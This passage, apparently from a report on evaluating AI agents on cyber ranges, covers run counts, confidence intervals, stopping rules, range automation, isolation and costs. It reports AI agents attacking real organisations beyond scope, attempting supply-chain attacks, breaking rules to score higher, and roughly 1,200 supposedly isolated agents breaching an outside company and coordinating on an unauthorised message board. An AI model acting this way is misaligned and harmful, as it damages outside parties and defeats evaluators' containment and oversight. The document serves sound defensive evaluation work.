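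With the variances above and $85 per run, this gives about 7 runs per scenario if a new scenario costs $2,000, and about 75 if it costs $200,000. Running each scenario many times makes sense on an expensive range, as long as the evaluators limit their claims to the scenarios they have.

AISI averages five runs for its newer models on its capture-the-flag tasks. It estimates time horizons from a collection of small tasks, and doesn't use its ranges for this because it had only two of them in May 2026.

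AISI used hierarchical resampling, a form of the bootstrap, to calculate the uncertainty of the time horizons. It drew tasks at random from the original set, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. It then drew runs for each of these tasks in the same way and recalculated the time horizon from the full resample. AISI repeated this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as its interval. Resampling only the runs would have left out the uncertainty due to the choice of tasks.

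Bootstrapping can't make up for missing scenarios. The later Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in 60% of runs on The Last Ones and 30% on Cooling Tower. Drawing two ranges with replacement from these two can only give The Last Ones twice, Cooling Tower twice or one of each, so the average before resampling the runs is always 60%, 30% or 45%. These results don't show how the model would do on a third range. The bootstrap also can't estimate uncertainty when all the runs succeed, since every resample of 12 successes contains 12 successes.

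When two models attempt the same scenarios, evaluators should calculate the difference between their scores on each scenario and then average the differences. This removes the variation in scenario difficulty that affects both models equally. Suppose both models have the variances given above, but the true difference between them varies across scenarios with a standard deviation of only 0.10. With ten scenarios and two runs of each per model, the standard error of the average difference is 0.13. It would be 0.17 if each model had attempted a different set of ten scenarios.

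### Studies of repeated identical runs

Several studies in 2026 measured how much AI agents' results vary when nothing is changed on purpose, but none tested network intrusion.

The largest study of variation between repeated runs is *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026). They tested three models with two scaffolds on 500 software-repair tasks. They ran each combination at two settings of temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, and repeated the full set of tasks ten times at each setting, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The same agent's overall success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst repetitions. A developer who ran the tasks once before changing an agent and once after could easily mistake such a difference for progress.

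A range owner can't avoid repeated runs by setting the model's temperature to zero. In theory, this setting makes a model repeat itself exactly, but rounding and parallel processing on the provider's computers still cause small differences, and the variation did not shrink. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, after which the agents pursued different solutions.

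Bjarnason and colleagues also found a large gap between occasional and consistent success. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five.

These success rates vary by only a few points because each is an average over 500 tasks, which cancels out much of the effect of chance. With ten runs on a single cyber range, the standard error for an agent with a 30% success rate is 14.5 points.

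In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied a single task, in which agents had to improve a program that predicts which American flights will leave late. The researchers scored the program on a million flights that the agents never saw, using AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Six combinations of agent software and model each made 52 runs under fixed settings, accounting for 312 of the study's 584 runs.

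The typical standard deviation between runs of the same combination was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst combinations. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared pairs of combinations on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the two apart reliably would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

Choosing the best of three runs that followed the rules still produced a better program, raising the typical score by 0.0081 over a single run. Ten of the 312 runs broke restrictions on the use of data, including the seven with the highest scores. Evaluators who keep an agent's best run should therefore first check that it followed the rules.

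A range owner has to use pilot runs on several scenarios to estimate how much success rates differ between networks, because none of these studies provides that information. A rough estimate is enough for planning.

### Rates of rare acts

If n independent runs contain no unwanted act, the highest rate that would produce this result at least 5% of the time is about 3/n. After a hundred such runs, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3% by this standard.

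AISI's *Incident Report* describes a trial in July 2026 in which agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. At that rate, a new trial would need 36 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such act. But the rate is an average across seven models and does not describe any one of them. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 acts to Claude Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 must account for nine of the ten runs.

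| Model | Runs with an unsanctioned act | Rate | Exact 95% interval | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10–36% | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.1–15% | 104 |
| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0–8% | Unknown |
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8% | 4–15% | 36 |

The real uncertainty is larger than these intervals because the runs were not independent. Later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online. Conditions also differed between runs. In some, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the permitted scope. The rates describe this mixture of runs and can't predict how often the models would do the same elsewhere.

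Help Net Security reports the rates of simulated supply-chain attacks in AISI's tests (29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5) but not the number of runs, which a reader needs to judge those rates. If all three models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both nonzero percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. The exact confidence intervals would then be 17% to 44% for Astra, 1% to 17% for Sol and 0% to 7% for GPT-5.5, so the zero rate would be weak evidence that GPT-5.5 attacks less often than Sol. The same percentages from ten times as many runs would be conclusive evidence.

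Rates also depend on the agent's instructions, so a percentage reported without them is easy to misuse. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still completed attacks on simulated internet targets, but only occasionally. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, cites a rate of up to 12% from AISI's evaluation for cases where it was unclear whether the internet was in scope.

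OpenAI used far more runs to measure rarer behaviour, simulating tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks (roughly one in 1,600), compared with 73 for Sol (roughly one in 740). This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a trial of 100 such tasks would have had about a 94% chance of producing no serious flag for Astra.

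Astra did better than Sol on OpenAI's everyday coding tasks and worse in AISI's simulated attacks. Both results can be right, because the two sets of tests gave the models different opportunities and reasons to misbehave. A range owner should therefore measure unwanted acts in the situations that matter for the intended use, even if a developer has recorded many runs without such acts in other situations.

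Comparing two rare rates is especially expensive. Telling 1% from 2% with 80% power takes about 2,300 runs per model, or almost $200,000 in fees per model at $85 per run. Evaluators can spend less by starting shorter runs just before the act becomes possible. AISI's simulations drew on earlier incidents in a similar way. The resulting rate applies to agents that have reached the starting point of the shorter runs, so evaluators have to multiply it by the chance of reaching that point to estimate how often the act would occur in full runs.

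### When to stop

The simplest rule is to choose the number of runs beforehand and complete them all. Stopping when the result looks good biases it. Suppose evaluators run an agent until its first success, then report one success divided by the number of runs. If the true success rate is 30%, the average reported rate will be 52%, because an agent that succeeds in its first run gets 100%. Repeated checks also bias comparisons. If evaluators test for a difference after each of five equal batches and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, they will find a difference between two identical models about 14% of the time.

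Human cyber tests often have no statistical rule for when to stop. In *A Statistical Review of the Cyber Test Process*, Lardieri, Harrison and colleagues (2024) report that most teams at American defence programmes continue until they run out of money or time. They propose that teams record how many new weaknesses they find each day, fit a curve to the declining numbers, and stop once they have found about 90% of the predicted total. They acknowledge that teams regularly find critical weaknesses late in testing.

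This rule suits a range owner who wants to know how many routes into a network an agent can find. If the last ten runs used only routes seen before, further runs will probably add little. The rule doesn't help estimate a success rate, because a run that repeats a known route is as useful for that estimate as one that finds a new route.

A stopping rule based on precision can reduce the number of runs without favouring any result. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* presents optstop, a program that keeps running tasks whose results are uncertain and stops the others. It calculates a Bayesian interval for each task and for the whole set, and stops when the interval is narrow enough or no longer changing. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, it requires more data, because a single rare success may be what the test is meant to find. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the tasks have to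 run in random order, or the early estimates will depend on which tasks came first.

The program cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs in its validation tests without changing the conclusions. Those tests used public benchmarks, such as mathematics and science questions, and *Knowing When to Stop* reports that they had 200 items with ten repetitions each. A trial on one cyber range has far fewer runs to cut. For an agent with a 30% success rate, an interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points takes about 81 runs, so a ten-run trial would not reach that precision. AISI suggests first trying the program on a finished evaluation, then letting it report what it would have stopped, and only then letting it stop runs.

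Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations, also lets evaluators write their own stopping rules. AISI's *Early Stopping* suggests, for example, skipping the remaining repetitions of a task after several consistent results. This is risky when evaluators are measuring reliability. An agent with an 80% success rate has a 51% chance of succeeding three times in a row, and evaluators who stopped there would record its success rate as 100%.

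If money might run out, the evaluators should do the runs in blocks, which also keeps the numbers of runs equal. They can then stop after any complete block because of cost, provided they decide without looking at the results.

### A specimen result

A published result needs enough detail for readers to calculate the interval themselves and to see which agent and network it applies to. For the full water-company scenario, an invented result could read:

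> Model X (version of 3 November 2026, high reasoning effort, safeguards off) attempted the full water-company scenario on range version 7, using scaffold Y 1.4, on 10–20 November 2026. Each run started on an employee's computer, with no passwords for other machines, and the goal was to stop the pump for 60 seconds. There were no defenders, hints, human help or internet access. Each run was limited to 100 million tokens, with no time limit. The number of runs was fixed beforehand at 60, and all 60 were counted. The agent succeeded in 18 of them (30%, exact 95% interval 19–43%, for this scenario only). It read the planted file in 55 runs and entered the engineer's computer in 21. It used 293 million tokens per success, including those used in failed runs, and model fees were $249 per success. It never refused. Two runs were void after power failures, and both were repeated. The agent attacked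 off-limits machines in 0 of 60 runs (exact 95% interval 0–6%). The instructions, scoring rules and results of each run are published.

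## Operating the range for hundreds of independent runs

For each event on an exercise range, a customer books the range, staff spend weeks or months building a network, many people operate it for a few days, and staff then take it down. On a trial range, staff store a definition of each scenario, and software starts a fresh copy whenever a run is due. Both kinds of range can use the same machines, but an exercise range takes far more human work to set up each time.

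### The US National Cyber Range

DARPA developed the National Cyber Range between 2009 and 2012, and its original aims were close to those of a range for repeated trials. The programme manager, VanPutte, complained in *The Future of Cyber Experimentation and Testing* that staff configured existing testbeds by hand and set rigid test schedules months in advance. He wanted a range that could run several tests at once and return quickly to a clean state. According to Route Fifty's *DARPA builds Cyber Range to test security measures* (2010), DARPA wanted automation to reduce manual set-up and leave more time for experiments. DARPA also promised neutral observers and controllers, in effect a built-in white cell, in an early fact sheet, *The National Cyber Range*.

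Pentagon organisations ran seven large experiments on the National Cyber Range during its one-year trial phase, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *National Cyber Range Completes Beta Phase*. The Test Resource Management Center, a Pentagon office for test facilities, took over the range in October 2012. In *Cyber Range Infrastructure Limitations and Needs of Tomorrow*, Urias, Stout and colleagues count 8 uses in fiscal year 2013 and 58 in 2016, most often for training and exercises. Other ranges were also busy; the Department of Defense Inspector General's *DoD Cyber Range Capabilities Not Fully Developed to Meet Increasing Demand* (2015) covers four of the department's ranges.

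Customers and range staff settle an event's scope in a series of technical meetings before the event gets a date, according to the Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range*. The staff then build the network, run the event, write a report and sanitise every machine, erasing it so thoroughly that another customer can use it at a different secrecy level. In *The National Cyber Range* (2015), Christensen, the range's director, writes that managers held a monthly review to add events to the schedule or move them.

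Christensen claimed that automation had cut timelines from "weeks or months to hours or days". That is plausible for building a network, but software can't do much to shorten the meetings or the wait for a date. According to C4ISRNET's *Here's what the Pentagon's persistent cyber training platform might look like* (2017), ManTech, a contractor with its own range, needed "a handful of weeks" on average to set up a network, even though it stored earlier networks for reuse. Vykopal and colleagues reported that preparing an exercise takes several months, and found that organisers could skip the full rehearsal after one or two repetitions.

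Christensen also listed returning to a checkpoint and repeating complex tests among the reasons to use the range, so it could probably have hosted repeated trials in 2015. But the range held only 58 events in 2016, fewer than the number of runs in one modest trial. If every run needed its own meetings, build and report, a trial would take years. A range owner with an event calendar should therefore book the whole trial as one long event and automate everything inside it.

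### Automated runs in 2002

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory automated most of a run more than twenty years ago. In 1998 and 1999, it had run tests for DARPA on intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for attacks. Getting good results took about four months for each new system. Attacks failed and machines crashed for reasons that were hard to predict. *LARIAT*, by Rossey, Cunningham and colleagues, describes the testbed that the laboratory built in response.

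The user chose the background traffic, the attacks and the duration, and software carried out the other seven steps. It checked that every machine and service was responding, reset accounts and logs, sent each machine its settings, prepared the scripts and ran the traffic and attacks. It then looked for evidence on the victim machines that each attack had worked, and cleaned up. Cleaning up after some attacks meant replacing one damaged file, while others required restoring an entire disk from a stored image. The software also closed any open sessions, so that the next run started from the same state even if someone had stopped the previous one early.

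Two of the laboratory's design choices suit trials of AI agents. Each step of an attack came with a list of what it needed and provided, so the software could skip any that depended on a failed step. The software also sent all its instructions before the run, which kept control messages off the network during play. An AI agent that saw such messages might trace them to the evaluators' machines.

In 2002, automatic scoring of the detection systems was still only planned, because each manufacturer wrote alerts in its own format. LARIAT used scripted attackers because it was testing the defence. In a trial where the agent attacks, running a scripted attack first is still a useful check that the network works.

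### One run from build to destruction

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Build | Software creates the machines from the stored definition and puts new random strings in the target files |
| Health check | Software confirms that machines answer, services run, clocks agree and licences are valid |
| Known-answer test | A script carries out the intended attack from the starting point to the goal |
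| Start | Software restores the clean state and starts a new agent with an empty memory |
| Logging | Machines send their logs to a store outside the copy, and the scaffold records commands and tokens |
| Stop | The agent reaches the goal or its token limit, or a safety rule ends the run |
| Evidence capture | Software freezes the machines and saves the logs, the transcript and the changed parts of the disks |
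| Destruction | Software deletes the machines, accounts and keys, and confirms that nothing still answers |

The health check matters because an agent on a broken network can look incapable. Urias and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories describe several faults from large events. People changed settings without recording them, so staff had to reload machines several times. One device had to activate its licence online, but the network had no internet connection. Some virtual machines couldn't reach each other until staff moved them onto a single physical server, which showed that the switching between servers was unreliable.

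If the scripted attack used as the known-answer test succeeds and the agent then fails, a broken attack path is an unlikely explanation. But the scripted attack leaves behind open sessions, log entries and perhaps changed passwords, so the software has to restore the clean state before the agent starts.

Other routes may be open even when a test of the intended route succeeds, so a second script should try connections that ought to fail. Such a script would probably have found the router fault on Zero Energy. That range had no planned route for a known-answer test to follow, but evaluators can still check individual services and forbidden connections on a range like it.

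Hundreds of runs also need automatic rules for programs that hang. In RAND's retest with Claude Code, Sperisen and colleagues needed a little human oversight to work around hung processes. Doing that for 20 agents overnight would be burdensome. Software could end any command that has produced no output and used no processor time for 30 minutes, and tell the agent that it did so. Checking processor time avoids ending a command that is still working without producing output, such as one trying a long list of passwords.

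Saving complete disks takes a lot of storage. If a copy of the range has 20 machines with 40 gigabytes each, one run produces 800 gigabytes and 100 runs produce 80 terabytes. If an agent changes about 5% of the data, saving only the changes reduces the total to about 4 terabytes.

### Snapshots and full rebuilds

Some teaching platforms already reset their networks automatically. The U.S. Cyber Range's *Range Platform* lets instructors choose between networks that keep changes between sessions and networks that return to their original state. A trial needs the second kind, which the range owner can produce with snapshots or full rebuilds.

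A snapshot is a stored image of a machine at one moment. Restoring it usually takes seconds or minutes, while a full rebuild, which installs and configures every machine from the definition, can take hours. A restored machine may start with an old clock, and by default Windows domain logins can fail if two machines' clocks differ by more than five minutes. Windows machines also change their domain passwords every 30 days by default, so a machine restored alone may have a password that no longer matches the domain's record. Staff should therefore take and restore the snapshots of a whole network together.

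Snapshots also preserve repairs that nobody wrote down. If an engineer fixes a service by hand just before taking one, the service will work in the snapshot but fail when rebuilt from the stored definition. Vykopal and colleagues recommend describing the configuration in an automation tool such as Ansible, because ordinary documents soon become outdated. Rebuilding from a definition, however, may install a newer version of a program that lacks the flaw the attack depends on, unless the owner keeps a copy of every installation file.

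The best arrangement combines rebuilding with cloning. Staff rebuild the network for each new version of the scenario, test it and take one set of snapshots, which software clones for every run. A weekly rebuild shows whether the definition still produces the same network.

Neither method resets anything outside the copy, such as notes in the scaffold or the old alerts in Microsoft's cloud that troubled Prinos and Brush. The owner has to clear these separately.

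### A schedule and a cost for 100 runs

Suppose a trial compares two models on ten scenarios, with five runs of each model on each scenario. Each of the 100 runs lasts 12 hours, and the other steps add two hours. The fees below assume $168 per run, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in November 2026. They also assume invented prices of $5 per hour to host each copy and $60 per hour for a person on watch.

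| | One copy | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 100 | 5 |
| Total time | 1,400 hours (58 days) | 70 hours (just under 3 days) |
| Model fees | $16,800 | $16,800 |
| Hosting | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| One person on watch at all times | $84,000 | $4,200 |
| Total | $107,800 | $28,000 |

Parallel copies save most of the money because people have to watch the range for three days instead of two months. Even with three people on watch at once, the 20 copies would cost only $36,400. Model fees would rise from $16,800 to $29,850 if the second model were as expensive as GPT-6 Astra, which has a median cost of $429 per run.

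With 20 copies, each round is one complete block, so the next round can't start until the slowest run finishes. If one run in every block took 20 hours, the trial would last 110 hours instead of 70.

Twenty copies of a 20-machine network need 400 virtual machines. In 2015 the National Cyber Range could run about 40,000, according to Christensen, so a large range has plenty of capacity. The model provider's token throughput may be a tighter limit. If every agent used 73 million tokens in its 12 hours, 20 agents would need about two million tokens a minute. The owner should arrange that rate with the provider beforehand.

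Copies on shared hardware can also slow each other down. *Repeatable Experimentation for Cybersecurity Moving Target Defense* (Acosta, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that packages an experiment into one file, clones it and runs the clones in parallel or in turn. The paper reports that running them in parallel did not affect the results. This is weak evidence for a company network with 20 busy machines, because the test attack was only a scan for open services on a network of four host machines, two switches and a controller. A range owner can run the known-answer script on one copy alone, then on all 20 copies at once, and compare the times.

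Running one copy at a time avoids this competition but takes two months, during which everything else can change. The National Cyber Range (2017) reports that it stopped operating from about mid-August to the end of October for a security review and new equipment, and that its improvements included five times as much computing capacity. A trial that spanned this pause would, in effect, have used two different ranges.

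### Physical industrial equipment

Software can copy a simulated pump 20 times, but a real pump can serve only one run at a time. If one of the ten scenarios used a single real pump, its ten runs would take 140 hours, twice as long as the rest of the trial would take on 20 copies. A second real pump would cut this to 70 hours.

Restoring a snapshot can't refill a tank or repair a burnt-out motor, and if an agent overwrites the controller's built-in software, an engineer may have to reload it by hand. Parts also wear, so the equipment may be slightly different by the last run. The physical process can't be sped up either, so a tank that takes 40 minutes to fill will take that long in every run, even though VanPutte wanted the National Cyber Range to run tests faster or slower than real time.

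A sensible compromise is to use simulated equipment for the counted runs, then replay a few successful attacks on the real pump. If the recorded commands stop the simulated pump but not the real one, the simulation is probably too easy to attack, and the success rate applies only to the simulation.

### How one run can affect another

In RAND's retest, one model built on another's progress, which shows how easily runs can lose their independence. Sperisen and colleagues present this as a danger for organisations that repair only part of the damage after an attack. In a trial, it would also spoil the comparison between models, because the second would get credit for the first one's work. Randomising the order would spread this advantage between the models, but both success rates would still be too high.

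| What runs share | What can go wrong | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Files and open sessions | An agent starts with part of the attack already done | Destroy the copy after each run |
| Accounts | One agent locks out another or finds its files | Create separate accounts and keys for every run |
| Services, such as a store of downloadable tools | An agent overloads the service or leaves notes there | Give each copy its own |
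| Memory | The scaffold supplies notes from an earlier attempt | Start with an empty memory and confirm that it is empty |
| A connection between copies | Agents pass on what they find | Block the connection and monitor for attempts |

Agents may communicate even when evaluators believe they are isolated. In August 2026, METR reported on an OpenAI cyber evaluation in which agents had broken into Hugging Face, an outside company. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Such runs can't count as independent attempts, because one agent may succeed by using another's discovery.

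Because each copy has its own random strings in the target files, software can check for leaks by searching each transcript for strings from other copies. A match is strong evidence of a leak, but agents could exchange useful advice without passing on a string, so evaluators should also compare early and late rounds. If the same model keeps getting further from one round to the next, it may be benefiting from something left over from earlier rounds.

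Runs can also depend on each other without any communication. A slow server may make every run in one batch a little worse. If batches are of equal size, the number of independent runs that would give the same precision is

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of runs, m is the number in each batch, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between the results of two runs in the same batch. It is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if all runs in a batch always have the same result.

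Suppose evaluators run one agent on one scenario 100 times, in five batches of 20, and ρ is 0.1. Those runs are equivalent to 100/2.9, or about 34, independent runs. With a success rate of 30%, the standard error rises from 4.6 to 7.8 percentage points. Ten batches of ten would be equivalent to about 53 independent runs. At the same correlation, a single group of 1,200 communicating agents would be equivalent to only ten.

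Evaluators can't estimate ρ from a single batch because they have no other batch to compare it with, and even five batches give only a rough estimate. Differences between batches distort comparisons between models less if every batch includes every model, unless a batch's conditions help one model more than the other, as they helped the second model in RAND's retest.

### Staff and contracts

In repeated trials, the white cell does most of its work before the first run. A trial director approves the written rules and decides on changes between series. An engineer maintains the stored scenarios, and someone else checks the scores. During the runs, a duty officer watches for faults and escapes, with authority to stop a run but not to help the agent. In a small trial one person can do several of these jobs, but the duty officer needs colleagues to share the night shifts.

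Christensen describes two levels of service at the National Cyber Range. The range staff can do nearly everything, or they can hand over a tested network, leave the rest to the customer, and sanitise the network afterwards. The second option suits a trial better because the evaluators control the runs. ManTech offered a similar service, which C4ISRNET calls a self-managed "playground".

A contract written for exercises will usually need changes.

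| | Exercise | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner sells | Days on the range, with staff | Hours per copy, with a guaranteed number of copies at once |
| Proof that the network works | A rehearsal | A known-answer test before every run |
| Repairs | Staff repair the network during play | A repair that could affect results starts a new series |
| Faults | Staff compensate the team | The owner repeats void runs at no charge |
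| What the customer receives | A report and a debriefing | Logs, transcripts, the range version and a list of void runs |

SpecterOps already sells ranges to AI evaluators on similar terms. It offers managed hosting with service guarantees, several copies running at once, dozens of ready-made scenarios and known routes to the goal. A ready-made scenario saves months of work, but a model's developer may have practised on it. The buyer should ask who else has used it, and may want a private version for the runs that count towards the results.

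At the National Cyber Range, customers paid for their own staff, travel and special equipment, while the Pentagon funded the range. That arrangement doesn't clearly cover model fees or long hours of hosting, so the contract should specify who pays for them. It must also specify what happens when an exercise needs the same hardware as the trial. The owner can pause the trial after any complete block, then repeat the health checks and rerun the older comparison model before starting the next block.

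A long series also needs continuous monitoring, because even a rare escape becomes likely over enough runs. If an agent gets out of the range in one run in 1,000, the chance of at least one escape is about 10% in 100 runs and 63% in 1,000. Containment can also weaken during the series, for instance if an engineer opens a connection for an update and forgets to close it. Software should therefore check before each run that outside addresses are unreachable from inside the copy of the range.

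The agent's machine doesn't need an internet connection to use the model. The scaffold can run outside the copy of the range and exchange text with the provider from there, sending the agent's machine only commands and receiving only their output. If the agent's machine reaches an outside address, the software should stop that run and the runs in every other copy with the same network settings, since those copies probably have the same gap.

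The duty officer also has to compare traffic across copies of the agent while the trial is running. A message from one agent to another may look harmless in a single transcript, but 20 copies sending data to the same unexpected place would be much easier to notice. Evaluators can throw out contaminated results after the last run, but by then it is too late to prevent an attack on an outside company.
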